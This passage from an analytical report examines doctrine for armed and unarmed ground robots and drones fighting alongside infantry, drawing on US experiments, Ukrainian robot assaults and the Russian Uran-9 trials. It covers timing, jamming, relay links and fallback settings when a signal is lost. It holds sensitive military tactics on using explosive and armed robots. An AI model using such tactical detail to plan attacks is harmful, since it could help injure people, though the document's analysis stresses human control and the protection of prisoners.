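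The platoon leader concentrates on how the air and ground machines overlap. The radio link largely determines how far forward the ground line can go. At Fort Irwin the platoon found that robots could go further when a drone relayed their signal, and Young and Winstead would like an extra aircraft just for relaying.

The lines also move unevenly. If one robot gets stuck in a ditch and the squad behind it walks past, that squad no longer has a robot between it and the enemy. Doctrine should require the operator to warn the squad of this in the first report after a breakdown, before describing the fault.

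### Timing the gaps

The drones go out first. Their operators search the route and watch "named areas of interest", places such as a bridge or a wood where seeing enemy activity would help the commander choose a plan. If they find an armoured vehicle, the commander can have it struck from the air, bring up the ground robots or take another route.

The ground robots then move towards the enemy and either open fire or draw enemy fire. Their section leader has to keep the objective under continuous fire while the rifle squads close in. The robots must stop firing or shift to another target before the soldiers arrive. The leader of the assaulting platoon should probably give the signal for this, because a gunner who sees the ground only through a robot's camera can easily misjudge how near the soldiers are.

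Young and Winstead set no standard distances between the lines. If the gap between robots and soldiers is too narrow, a machine gun firing at the robots can also hit the soldiers. If it is too wide, the robots may run out of ammunition before the infantry can use the time the robots have given them. A gun with 300 rounds that fires 50 a minute runs out in six minutes, and soldiers walking at 3 kilometres an hour cover only 300 metres in that time.

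A commander can tie each step of the attack to a time or to an event. "Cross at 05:10" is a simple order, but the soldiers will cross then even if every robot is stuck. The commander could instead order them to cross once two robots are firing on the trench and a drone has checked the near side of it. This requires more radio traffic, which the enemy may interrupt, so the order also needs a time at which to cancel the attack if no reports have arrived. The company commander should personally decide whether to cross, because from then on the attack risks lives as well as equipment.

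### What the platoon found at Capstone 4

In March 2024 the platoon took part in Project Convergence Capstone 4, a large experiment at the National Training Center in the California desert. The platoon worked for a cavalry squadron and a parachute infantry battalion against the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which plays the enemy there. The visit included what the Army calls its first battalion-level live-fire exercise with integrated robots.

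Young and Winstead report that the air section had "tremendous success", destroying whole platoons and armoured vehicles before any soldier fired a shot. The ground robots drew direct and indirect fire away from soldiers, but the Army still had much to do to make them sturdier, keep them powered and control them at a distance.

These results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Young and Winstead combine Capstone 4 with earlier exercises and give no count of vehicles hit, robots lost or soldiers spared. They also report no attack on the same objective without robots, which would have shown how much difference the robots made. Young commanded the company that ran the experiment. Soldiers playing the enemy in an exercise may fire at a robot out of curiosity, whereas an enemy who has fought robots for a month may ignore them and wait for the infantry.

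The clearest finding is that the riflemen in front often opened fire before the robots could, which gave away where the people were. The French infantry that de Boisboissel watched had almost the opposite problem, since they slowed to the robot's pace. Both problems can arise when soldiers and robots move at different speeds.

Suppose that robots start 300 metres ahead and cover rough ground at 2 kilometres an hour, while the soldiers walk at 3. The soldiers will catch up in 18 minutes. If they keep walking, they will meet the enemy first. If they slow down to match the robots, they will need 18 minutes instead of 12 to cross a 600-metre field, which gives enemy drones and artillery half as much time again to find them. (Tanks make the problem worse. Rainey said that a second experimental platoon, for mechanised units, would begin with defence until its robots could keep up.)

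A commander can avoid some of this by sending the robots earlier and keeping the soldiers under cover until the robots are in place. The plan also needs a rule against firing early. Until the robots have engaged, the lead platoon could stay under the standard order "weapons hold", which lets soldiers shoot only in self-defence or when told to. The self-defence exception has to stay, because a rifleman face to face with an enemy soldier can't wait for a robot to arrive and draw fire.

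### Robots in the fifth phase

Some of the more successful Ukrainian units bring in their armed robots much later. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a study from the London defence institute RUSI, divides their attacks into seven phases, usually spread over five to ten days. The study draws on interviews and on field visits up to August 2025, and presents the phases as a synthesis of several officers' accounts, not as official doctrine.

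The units survey the area, mostly with drones, then isolate the defenders by striking their guns and mining their supply routes. They then destroy positions one at a time. Next they keep drones overhead constantly, so that the surviving defenders dare not move. In the fifth phase, suppression, armed ground robots move up to one side of the planned attack, where they can keep firing as the infantry approach. They hold their fire until the assault force is ready. Infantry then clear the trenches with grenades, preferably with tanks and armoured carriers beside them. In the last phase, fresh infantry replace the assault force and dig new positions, partly with materials that robots and drones bring up.

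In the American scheme, a robot makes contact early to locate the enemy. The Ukrainian units in this study have already located the enemy by watching for days, and they use the robot to fire a machine gun without putting a soldier behind it. A robot that drew fire on the first day of watching would only warn the defenders. A doctrine writer could keep both uses, sending robots to make contact early in an attack on the march, when enemy positions are unknown, and to provide machine-gun fire in a planned attack on trenches.

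According to Ukrainian officers, attackers using these methods lose about 5 per cent of the force in successful attacks in good terrain and 10 per cent in bad, compared with up to 50 per cent in unsuccessful assaults without them. This comparison favours the method because it sets successes against failures. The officers' other explanation for the low losses, that commanders can halt the operation at any phase if conditions turn against them, is more useful to a planner. Halting protects soldiers whether or not the plan includes robots.

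### The disputed attack in Latakia

One of the earliest claims of a robot assault dates from January 2016, when Russian media reported that Syrian government troops had taken a hill in Latakia province the month before with Russian robots in the lead. The force reportedly included six tracked Platform-M robots and four wheeled Argo robots, along with drones and self-propelled artillery. The robots supposedly drove to within about 100 metres of the defenders and drew their fire, the artillery destroyed whatever had fired, and Syrian infantry followed a short way behind. Russian media claimed that about 70 opposition fighters died in 20 minutes, while four Syrian soldiers were wounded.

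Outside analysts have not been able to confirm the attack, and its lopsided result is suspicious. A doctrine writer should not count it as evidence that robot assaults work. Even in the Russian version, operators drove the robots, gun crews did much of the killing, and infantry had to take the hill.

### Khartiia's assault near Lyptsi

The evidence for the next case is much better. On 20 December 2024, a spokesperson for Ukraine's 13th National Guard Brigade, known as Khartiia, said the brigade had attacked near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with robots instead of infantry. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* (2024) attributed the claim to the brigade and noted that the spokesperson had not given the date or positions. Officers later gave interviews, and journalists saw footage.

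The brigade's commander gave the drone units a week to organise the attack. An officer with the call sign "Mathematician" expected it to fail, according to Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025). The units rehearsed three times and moved the machines to their starting points 48 hours before the attack. They used explosive ground robots, at least one ground robot with a machine gun, large drones that dropped bombs, and first-person-view drones, including one that carried a rifle.

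In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s First Robot-Only Assault*, a staff officer, "Shuhai", said that the planners did not have to allow for shock or combat stress in the assault force, but had to pay far more attention to communications and terrain than they would for infantry. They mapped exact routes from detailed aerial images and had to update them almost daily, because one rainstorm could make a path impassable.

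The attack took an hour or two. One explosive robot blew up its target in dense forest, and the blast cleared enough trees for the drones to see the whole position. Another got stuck in the dirt on the way in, and the machine-gun robot bogged down on the way back. The planners had defined success as every drone reaching and hitting its target, so the attack fell a little short of their strict standard. Russian mortars and drones targeted the robots but destroyed none, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Conducts the First-Ever Assault Done Exclusively with Drones*.

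Accounts differ on the number of machines. The spokesperson mentioned dozens of ground robots with machine guns, but the officers described several dozen machines of all kinds. Mathematician put the total at around 30, while the Wall Street Journal counted 50 aerial drones alone, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots*. The counts may differ partly because only some include the scouting drones. The claims of Russian panic rest on radio intercepts that the brigade described to reporters.

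The attack can fairly be called "robot-only" for its first hour or two. Just under 100 soldiers took part as pilots, planners and support staff, about three for each of Mathematician's 30 drones. The units used no swarm software, so each machine had its own operator. The robots made the position much less dangerous to take, and infantry moved in and secured it right after the ground robots finished. Ukrainian troops still held it in February 2025.

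### The surrender announced in July 2025

On 9 July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said that Russian soldiers in Kharkiv region had surrendered to its robots. The brigade released a video but did not say when the operation took place, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian assault brigade captures Russian troops using only drones and robots* (2025).

By that account, first-person-view drones and ground robots carrying explosives attacked a fortified treeline that neighbouring units had already tried to take twice (Espreso, *3rd Assault Brigade captures Russian troops using only drones and robots*). As another robot approached a wrecked dugout, the survivors held up a piece of cardboard on which they had written that they wanted to surrender. A drone crew saw it, and two Russians then followed drones to the Ukrainian lines, where soldiers took them prisoner (Militarnyi, *Ukrainian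 Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*).

Infantry did not fight in the attack, but they had to be close by. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reports that the infantry moved in once the Russians had surrendered and the treeline was clear. Zinkevych, whose unit NC13 ran the robots, said in LB.ua's *Вдалося імітувати атаку штурмової групи* (2026) that the infantry occupied the position 15 minutes later without firing a shot.

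The brigade called this the first confirmed successful assault with only unmanned machines, though Khartiia has a good claim to have done the same seven months earlier. Politicians and journalists have since confused the two attacks. In 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy praised an operation in which unmanned machines alone took a position and its defenders surrendered. 404 Media suggested it could be the Khartiia attack. Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t* traced it to the July announcement, which fits better because Khartiia's officers mentioned no prisoners.

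The video and the prisoners make the central claim believable, but the phrase "surrender to robots" leaves out the most important decision of the day. The two Russians surrendered to a person they could not see, who read the message on the cardboard, believed it and decided to stop a robot full of explosives.

### Operation Vivaldi

Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counteroffensive near Lyman in northern Donetsk region, is the best example so far of robots in a large attack. The Third Army Corps, which includes the 3rd Assault Brigade, revealed it in September 2026. It ran from March to October, according to *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power* (Axe, 2026).

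Before the advance on the village of Shandryholove, robots cleared mines from 30 kilometres of routes in two nights, UNITED24 Media's *Operation Vivaldi* reports. The corps estimated that two companies of engineers would have needed about a week. It also said that robots cleared about 60 per cent of the anti-personnel mines in its area, leaving the rest to other methods. Some attack robots fired two Bullspike grenade launchers at Russian positions and then blew themselves up inside the shelters, according to Mukhina's *New Vivaldi tactic* (2026). Zinkevych told LB.ua that his unit had also used robots for deception, imitating an assault group's attack.

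The newest tactic was to use heavy drones to carry explosive robots over the front. On NC13's first attempt, pilots set two robots down 15 kilometres behind the front line, but Russian troops noticed them moving and destroyed both. Later that day the unit dropped two more in the same area, and these destroyed a place where Russian soldiers rested and regrouped. Zinkevych says about 80 per cent of his robot missions succeed, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's 3rd Corps makes history by dropping combat robots behind Russian lines*, but he does not give the number of missions or define success.

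The operation relied heavily on people and older weapons. Crewed aircraft bombed targets behind the Russian front for months before the first ground advance. During the offensive, artillery hit command posts and crossings, and air defence and electronic warfare kept Russian scouting drones from discovering the plan, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Makes World-First Airborne Robot Assault Behind Russian Lines During Counteroffensive*. Infantry assault groups then advanced. Axe calls Vivaldi a classic combined-arms operation with a robotic twist, which seems right.

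The size of the success is less certain. The corps claimed 125 square kilometres by 20 September, and Tucha gave 176 square kilometres and at least 250 prisoners in early October. Axe's figure of about 34 square miles, or 88 square kilometres, is half of Tucha's. The sources may differ in how they count ground that neither side firmly held. Even the lowest figure is a real advance against a larger force, but these figures don't show how much the robots contributed to it.

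### The failed attack by 28 robots

In early November 2026, Russian Telegram channels reported that the same corps had attacked near Lyman with 28 armed ground robots. Two carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 each carried two AT4 anti-tank launchers, and eight were explosive robots. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* attributes all these figures, and the claim that Russian forces repelled the attack, to Russian sources.

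No Ukrainian infantry took part in the fight against units of Russia's 144th Motor Rifle Division near the Zherebets river, according to 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026). Its Russian sources said that first-person-view drones and air-dropped bombs had stopped the robots. Axe also accepts that the Russian drones won.

Russian channels had a motive to claim a victory, but they also called the attack a worrying development, and there was footage of the fighting. So there probably was a failed attack, but the mix of weapons is less certain. For instance, the corps' robots had carried pairs of Bullspike launchers in September, so observers may have mistaken one kind of launcher for another.

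If the list is right, the robots also could not fire for long. An AT4 fires once, so the 18 robots had 36 shots between them. Only the two grenade launchers could suppress the defenders for long, and nobody was following behind to take advantage of that. Even if the attack had succeeded, nobody would have held the treeline until soldiers arrived.

24 Канал calls the attack a success of another kind, since no Ukrainian soldier died in it. But an army can also avoid casualties by not attacking, so the attack has to be judged by what the lost robots achieved. They may have used up Russian drones or revealed where the drones' pilots were, although none of these sources reports such a gain. Axe argues that Ukraine is building so many robots that the next 28 might get through, but numbers alone may not be decisive. 24 Канал reports that in May Ukraine's 100th Mechanised Brigade carried out a successful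 local assault with just three robots. One distracted the defenders while another delivered 300 kilograms of explosive to their shelter.

### Absent soldiers, present decisions

In the Ukrainian attacks, robots went in place of soldiers, but people still made most of the decisions. Each machine at Lyptsi had a pilot, so the attack was not fully autonomous, as Ryan points out. 24 Канал says the robots that drones dropped behind Russian lines moved to their targets autonomously, but Zinkevych credits operators on duty and describes the work of keeping in contact with the machines. John Hardie, an analyst at the Foundation for the Defense of Democracies, told reporters in February 2026 that ground robots still needed constant attention because they could not navigate reliably alone. Their operators also had to stay in frequent contact with the crews flying drones overhead.

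Removing people from the scene can still make their decisions worse. A soldier at the entrance to a dugout may hear someone moaning or shouting that they give up. The operator of an explosive robot may have only a shaky picture of a dark doorway, and cannot reverse the decision after the detonation. Commanders who send robots into shelters should therefore keep a drone watching each entrance and, where the danger allows, pause before the second charge, as NC13's crew in effect did in July 2025. The operator can wait because a false surrender would put only a machine at risk, unless infantry are already crossing the open ground behind it.

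Infantry are still needed to hold what the robots take. NC13's 45-day defence suggests that an armed tracked robot can deny the enemy a position for weeks if people nearby service it and drones keep watch on its behalf. But it can't search a cellar, dig a new trench or find Russians who crept into the next wood overnight. RUSI concludes that infantry hold ground and will remain the core of Ukraine's fighting forces. Before a robot attack, a planner should decide which squad will occupy the position and how soon it can get there. In July 2025 the infantry took 15 minutes to arrive. A squad waiting that close is within easy reach of enemy drones, but if it waits an hour's walk away, the defenders may return first.

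People are needed even sooner when robots take prisoners, because the law requires captors to do more than hold their fire. The Third Geneva Convention requires them to treat prisoners humanely, care for the wounded and move prisoners out of danger as soon as possible. If fighting makes it impossible to move them, Additional Protocol I requires the captors to release them and take all feasible precautions for their safety.

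Doctrine can turn these duties into a short plan for every robot attack. The plan should name the person who can accept a surrender and halt the other machines. Neighbouring drone crews and artillery need to hear at once that the men walking across the field are prisoners. The guiding drone's pilot has to know a route through the mines, and a party of soldiers has to meet the prisoners, search them for weapons and guard them. A prisoner who can't walk is the hardest case. An evacuation robot might reach him, but he may need someone to lift him into it, and the only people nearby may be the comrades who surrendered with him.

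## Planning for lost signals, jamming and breakdown

If two men hold up a piece of cardboard in front of an explosive robot, its operator can stop it for them only if the picture reaches the operator and the command reaches the robot. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that soldiers still drive most ground robots remotely, which requires a constant link. If the link fails, the robot does whatever someone set it to do beforehand.

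The two directions of the link can fail separately. Live video needs far more capacity than steering commands, which need very little, so an operator may lose the picture while the robot still receives commands. Telling the robot to stop is then usually the only sensible command.

### The signal over a 20-kilometre route

Many early Ukrainian ground robots had a control range of two to five kilometres, according to Bidochko, but supply and evacuation routes now run for 15 to 20 kilometres and sometimes further. The robots typically travel at up to 15 kilometres an hour, so a 20-kilometre trip takes at least 80 minutes, or 2 hours 40 minutes there and back. Real trips are slower. The Maul that rescued the soldier after 33 days averaged about 11 kilometres an hour, partly on a damaged wheel, and would have needed nearly two hours to cover 20 kilometres.

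A chain of radio relays could cover the route. On a straight road, the number needed is

*(length of the route ÷ range of each radio) − 1, rounded up.*

Radios with a range of five kilometres would need three relays, making four hops, and radios with a range of two kilometres would need nine relays, making ten hops. The signal is lost if any hop fails. If each hop works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the signal gets through 81 per cent of the time over four hops and 60 per cent of the time over ten.

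Raising an antenna greatly extends its line of sight. Even on flat ground, the curve of the earth blocks the line between an operator's two-metre mast and a robot's one-metre antenna at less than nine kilometres, and trees or houses usually block it much sooner. A drone 100 metres up could have a clear line to the same robot at almost 40 kilometres, so one drone with a strong enough radio might replace all the relays on the ground. But if it can stay up for only 40 minutes, the unit needs four flights in a row to cover the fastest possible round trip.

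### Four kinds of link

Ukrainian units switch between four kinds of link, depending on the distance, the ground and the jamming.

| Link | How it works | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | The operator's antenna transmits straight to the robot. | Hills, buildings, bad weather, jamming |
| Aerial relay | A drone passes the radio signal on. | Short flights, enemy fire, wind, jamming |
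| Satellite | A terminal on the robot connects to the operator through a satellite. | Trees that hide the sky, too little capacity for video, jamming |
| Fibre-optic cable | A thin glass cable unreels behind the robot. | Length of the reel, explosions, passing vehicles, rough ground |

Radio often fails even without enemy jamming. Rivero, who drove a bomb disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013, writes for the Modern War Institute that losing line of sight around buildings and ditches was the most common reason his team's missions failed. The team leader then had to walk up and disarm the bomb by hand.

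A jammer masks a signal with noise, and it works better as the robot gets closer to it. In open space, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. A robot might start 5 kilometres from its operator and 15 kilometres from a jammer, then drive until those distances have swapped. The operator's signal at the robot is then a ninth as strong and the jamming is nine times as strong, so the jamming is 81 times stronger relative to the signal than it was at the start. The robot is therefore most likely to lose contact close to the jammer, which is also where it most needs its operator.

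Rivero adds that Ukrainian jammers also disrupt Ukrainian robots. A brigade can reduce this interference by telling robot crews when and on which frequencies its jammers will work, but a jammer crew facing an incoming drone can't wait for a robot to finish its delivery.

Most hills and buildings don't block satellite links. Ukrainian units use Starlink, the American satellite internet service, but Rivero says its terminals often provide as little as 10 megabits per second, which results in poor video. Bidochko reports that the connection from the robot to the satellite is often too slow for the continuous video that armed robots need.

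Bidochko adds that since mid-2026 Russia has also fielded jammers, including the Volna Kupol Garant, that flood the satellite frequencies Starlink terminals use. The Russians mainly target drones that fly far behind the front, but the jamming affects any ground robot on the same connection. A unit whose robots all use one satellite service could lose contact with all of them at once. Its backup should be a different kind of link, because a second terminal of the same kind would probably fail with the first.

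An enemy can't jam a fibre-optic cable, but people disagree about how useful it is on the ground. In Theatrum Belli, Bertrand Boyard, a retired French general who advises the president of the vehicle maker Arquus, writes that trials with ground robots were inconclusive because explosions and passing vehicles break the cable. Bidochko and Rivero both list fibre among the links that Ukrainian units use. Both accounts could be true if units save fibre for short trips. If a robot is carrying explosives on a one-way trip to a dugout 800 metres away, the cable only has to last a few minutes. A supply robot's cable has to last for hours on a road that other vehicles use, and the robot may drive over it on the way home.

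### The Uran-9 in Syria

Tactics depend on how far a robot can go from its operator, and the maker's figure can be badly wrong. Russia's Uran-9 is a ground robot the size of a small tank, armed with a 30-millimetre cannon and machine guns. It was supposed to fight in teams of three or four, up to three kilometres from its operators, or six for a whole team. Russia then tried it in combat in Syria.

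Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, presented the results at a conference in St Petersburg in early April 2018. *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018) summarises them in English. Among low-rise buildings, operators could control the robot from only 300 to 500 metres away. They lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half.

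Bendett says the robot lost up to nine-tenths of its control range, which slightly overstates the failure. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* gives 300 to 500 metres as the average in built-up areas, while three kilometres was a maximum that presumably assumed open ground. But the robot had to work among buildings in Syria, and an operator 300 metres behind it is within easy range of the machine guns it is fighting.

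The two long failures mattered most because together they could have lasted three hours, compared with at most 17 minutes for all the short ones. Nobody can turn these counts into a failure rate without knowing how many hours the robots operated.

The Uran-9 also had trouble with its rollers and suspension springs, its cannon sometimes fired late or not at all, and it could fire only when standing still. Bendett points out that outsiders could have guessed this last fault earlier, because a Russian publicity video had shown the robot firing its machine guns on the move but its cannon only at a halt, on a large open field.

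Anisimov concluded that such robots could not be effective in combat for another 10 to 15 years. He recommended using them alongside other troops, preferably for a single attack on a fixed position, with repair crews close by. Ukraine's armed robots have shown, well before 2028, that his forecast was too pessimistic. His advice was sounder, since driving explosives into a known dugout is now one of the main combat uses of Ukrainian ground robots.

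Russia accepted the Uran-9 into service anyway. Military Periscope (2019) reported that the manufacturer had almost finished the first production batch by January 2019. The engineers may have fixed some of the faults by then. Still, a manual that told operators to stay three kilometres back would have left them with no control in the streets where the trial took place. A unit should measure the control range itself, on ground like that where it will fight, and plan with that figure.

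### What an unarmed robot should do when it loses contact

A robot's fallback behaviour is what it is set to do when it loses its signal or a function fails. Two of the four basic choices are to continue and to return, and Bidochko lists the ability to do either after losing communications among the current priorities for autonomy in Ukraine.

| Fallback | What it costs | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
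| Stop and stay | The delivery, and often the robot | It blocks the only road, or sits in the same ditch that cut the signal. |
| Wait, then do something else | Time and battery charge | An enemy drone finds it first, or a casualty on board gets worse. |
| Return | The delivery | It meets soldiers who do not expect it, or leads the enemy to its operator. |
| Continue | The chance to change the plan | It drives into new mines, or delivers ammunition to a position the enemy has just taken. |

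The best choice depends partly on why the signal failed. If the robot has driven behind a building, reversing 20 metres will probably bring the signal back, whereas stopping will keep the robot out of contact. If a jammer is responsible, reversing 20 metres will make little difference. A radio can often help tell these cases apart, because jamming raises the noise it receives, while a building only weakens the signal.

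The timing of the response matters as much as the choice. At 15 kilometres an hour, a robot covers 250 metres in a minute, so it should normally stop after a few seconds without contact. It should wait longer before turning back. If the Uran-9 had turned back after ten seconds without a signal, it might have abandoned its task as many as 19 times. With a two-minute wait, it would have stayed put through all 17 short failures and turned back only twice.

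A commander also has to change the setting to suit the load and the stage of the trip. A robot that returns before it reaches a casualty leaves him behind, but once he is on board, returning takes him towards a surgeon. Stopping with a casualty on board is especially dangerous, since few could climb out and walk away as the Bizon's passenger did. An explosive robot should never return by itself with a live charge. It should stop and make the charge safe, and its crew should warn everyone nearby not to touch it.

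"Return" and "continue" also require the robot to know where it is. An enemy who jams the control link may jam satellite navigation too. A robot that can't navigate by camera or by tracking its wheel movement may then have no safe option but to stop, whatever its operator has selected.

A robot that automatically follows a soldier can lose its guide without losing any radio signal. If the soldier dives into a ditch under fire, a robot that continues could land on top of him, and a large vehicle that stays where it is would mark his hiding place. De Boisboissel's solution is for the robot to stop and then back away. This avoids both dangers, but the next soldier in the file may have dropped to the ground in the robot's path. The robot therefore needs a rear-facing sensor, and soldiers walking behind it should learn to take cover to the side. They should also test during exercises whether the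 robot reacts the same way when someone kneels to tie a bootlace.

For a supply run, the order could say:

> Stop after five seconds without a signal. After two minutes, reverse up to 50 metres. If there is still no contact after ten minutes, continue if you are within two kilometres of the squad. Otherwise return.

The distances and times are illustrative. The squad and any unit whose ground the robot crosses should also know them, so that nobody shoots at a robot they weren't expecting.

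### An armed robot that loses contact

In an order to an armed robot, "continue" hides a much larger decision.

Suppose that at 18:00 a captain writes an order for a robot to keep enemy infantry off a road junction until dawn. At 03:00 the enemy jams the link, and a man appears in the ditch. If the link were working, the operator would look at the man and decide whether he was an enemy. If the robot continues its mission without the link, the captain and an engineer have in effect made that decision without seeing him. The captain did so nine hours earlier by writing "enemy infantry", and the engineer did so by settling what the software would count as infantry. The captain may also have expected an operator to interpret those words.

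An article in War on the Rocks argues that the human judgment that matters is the decision to authorise force before anyone deploys the weapon, and that American forces must prepare to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. The argument is reasonable if an officer has considered and approved the robot acting alone, for example by permitting it to fire on vehicles on one road for a limited time. It does not hold for an order that assumed somebody would be watching.

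Another proposal, from the Modern War Institute, is to give machines a version of commander's intent, because a rigid mission plan can't adapt once the link is gone. That suits a supply robot looking for another track, but in an armed robot it leaves more decisions to the software when nobody can correct it.

Under the 2012 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle that lost communications was not to select and engage targets that an operator had not already chosen. The Pentagon left this rule out of the 2023 version, but other parts of the directive have a similar effect. Any weapon with an autonomous mode needs senior approval unless an exemption applies, and a robot that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails has such a mode, even if its crew never uses it on purpose.

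The exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against drones also looks doubtful once the link is lost, because it covers weapons that an operator can interrupt, and the operator can't do that without a signal. So an army that wants a supply robot's gun to keep shooting at drones during jamming should probably seek senior approval, even though the risk to people is small.

Just Security points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that forces use them semi-autonomously only because doctrine and policy require it. One wrong setting could let such a weapon fire without human approval when it loses its signal. The manual should name that setting and require a second person to check it before the robot leaves.

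A simple rule for all armed robots would be that losing the signal may reduce what a robot is allowed to do but never increase it. Otherwise the enemy, or a friendly jammer crew, could change who the robot may shoot by jamming its signal. The drawback of this rule is that jamming can stop the robot from firing.

The gun also needs a much shorter timer than the wheels. A heavy machine gun that keeps firing for five seconds after the link fails fires about 40 rounds with nobody watching. A half-second limit reduces that to about four. With the shorter limit, brief signal dropouts will sometimes interrupt the gun, which is a nuisance in an attack but easier to accept than 40 unsupervised rounds.

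When contact returns, the gun should stay off until the operator has looked around, because the people in front of it may now be friendly soldiers who have come to tow it away.

### Losing robots and getting them back

Robots can fail without enemy action, like the two that got stuck near Lyptsi. On most days in Ukraine, though, mines and first-person-view drones destroy or disable many of them.

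Maksym Vasylchenko, who heads the Ukrainian robot maker Tencore, said in late 2025 that one brigade working with the company reported losing two to five ground robots a day. At that rate, a brigade would lose 730 to 1,825 a year, and the 22,000 robots that Ukraine had contracted for by August 2026 would replace a year's losses for only 12 to 30 brigades. But 230 units were already reporting robot missions in May, so most of them must lose or use far fewer. Bidochko, who relays the figure, does not say whether "lost" includes robots later recovered, and a manufacturer has some interest in a high number.

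Boyard puts the average life of a ground robot near the front at one week. If that held for the same brigade, only about 14 to 35 of its robots would be working at any time. A $30,000 robot that lasts a week costs about $4,300 a day, excluding crew and repairs. Boyard concludes that such losses limit how much expensive AI an army can afford to put in each robot. More armour would only partly solve the problem because, as Bidochko notes, it also adds weight, heat and cost.

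Robots like these are attritable, meaning they are cheap enough to lose but still worth recovering and repairing. Boyard describes them as "consumable but repairable". They differ from explosive robots, which crews expect to lose on every successful mission. An early plan for France's Pendragon unit made a similar distinction among about 20 machines: 40 per cent would be consumable, 40 per cent could be sacrificed if the mission required it, and 20 per cent would be advanced models with better sensors and more firepower.

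Settling these categories before an attack keeps an operator from having to guess under pressure. But a robot's category has to change with its load, since even the cheapest robot is not expendable when it is carrying a wounded soldier.

A unit can lose soldiers while recovering a robot that was meant to save their lives. A stranded robot is easy to find, and an enemy drone crew may leave it alone and wait for the people who come for it. Doctrine should forbid sending soldiers into the open just to save the price of a robot. A casualty on board is a good reason to send them, and a robot blocking the only supply road may be another if a second robot can't push it aside.

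A commander can decide more calmly whether to send a robot to tow another robot. Suppose the tow has a 60 per cent chance of success, the stranded machine is worth half as much as a working one, and the towing robot has a 20 per cent chance of being destroyed. The expected gain is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3 of a robot, against an expected loss of 0.2. The attempt is barely worthwhile, and probably not worthwhile if Russian drones are already circling.

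Getting a robot back into service depends on the workshop. Rivero says that Ukrainian brigades put repair teams of 10 to 12 people in their drone and robot battalions, and that these teams can make spare parts, fix machines within hours and change radio frequencies to get round new Russian jamming. American bomb disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan routinely shipped broken robots back to the makers in Massachusetts. A brigade losing several robots a day would soon have none if it did the same. Rivero mentions a cheaper model for forward repair, a Lithuanian vehicle that costs about $36,000 and carries two technicians, a 3D printer and welding equipment.

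### Returning to manual control

Chaney's white paper recommends that every plan cover lost communications, degraded autonomy and a return to manual control. Degraded autonomy means the robot still works but can do less by itself, for instance because mud covers a camera or the robot can no longer determine its position. The recommendation is sound, but a planner has to consider all three together.

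Manual remote control, the obvious backup when self-driving software fails, needs a better signal than self-driving does. A robot that can follow a road alone may need only an occasional message, while a person steering it needs continuous video. If jamming blocks both satellite navigation and the video link, nobody can drive the robot from a distance, so the plan needs to include either a safe place for it to stop or a nearby soldier with a short-range controller.

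The unit also needs enough operators to take over when robots can't steer themselves. One person might supervise five supply robots while they drive themselves, but can steer only one at a time. If all five lose navigation to the same jammer, four have to stop until somebody is free. The order should specify which robot the operator takes over first, where the others can wait under cover, and which other soldiers can drive. Those soldiers need regular practice, because someone who has spent three months watching robots steer themselves may be slow to steer one in the dark.

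## Testing the doctrine and revising it

A draft manual for robots contains many guessed figures, such as how far ahead of the soldiers a robot should drive or how long it should wait for a lost signal to return. Testing can replace some of these guesses with evidence, but each kind of test misses something.

In *A Framework for Understanding Experiments*, Kass sets four conditions for a convincing military experiment. The unit must be able to use the new equipment properly. The results must be steady enough for a real change to stand out from chance, and the testers must be able to rule out other causes of that change. The findings must also apply to real operations. Kass argues that no single experiment can meet all four, because tight control makes it easier to find what caused a change but makes the test less like a battle. An army therefore needs a series of different tests.

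### From the map to the field

Suppose the draft lets soldiers cross open ground once two robots are firing on the enemy trench and a drone has checked its near side. Officers can first try this rule on a map, with colleagues playing the enemy and umpires deciding what happens. They may find out within an hour that two platoons are counting on the same drone. But they will not learn whether the robots can climb the bank in front of the trench, because an umpire decides that. It is also hard to say why one plan does better than another, since the players will have changed many things at once.

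According to War on the Rocks, the U.S. Marine Corps ran twenty major war games in two years to support a reorganisation plan called Force Design 2030. Even so, its commandant, Gen. David Berger, thought the Corps had historically done too little "proofing", which combines war games with experiments.

A computer can simulate the same attack a thousand times and change only the distance between the robots and the soldiers. This is the best way to detect a small effect and identify its cause, but the result depends on the assumptions. If a programmer gives every robot a 95 per cent chance of crossing a ditch, the simulation cannot show that the real figure is 60 per cent.

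In another kind of simulation, real operators use real controls to supervise simulated robots. This suits tests of the human role because testers can plant false alerts without anyone getting hurt. However, Kass warns that people often play differently against a computer than against other people.

Only a field trial includes mud, flat batteries and soldiers who have not slept. New equipment is also hardest to use there. Kass considers it almost a truism that the main lesson of most experiments is that the equipment was not ready. Units can rarely repeat a field trial often enough to separate a real effect from luck, and practice can distort the comparison. A company that attacks a hill without robots on Monday and with them on Tuesday may do better on Tuesday because it now knows the hill. Testers can allow for this by having a second company make the two attacks in the opposite order.

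Detecting rare mistakes takes far more repetition than a field trial allows. If operators handle 50 staged surrenders correctly, their true error rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. They would have to handle about 300 without a mistake before testers could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 1 per cent. Testers would have to run most of those in a simulator.

### An opponent who is free to adapt

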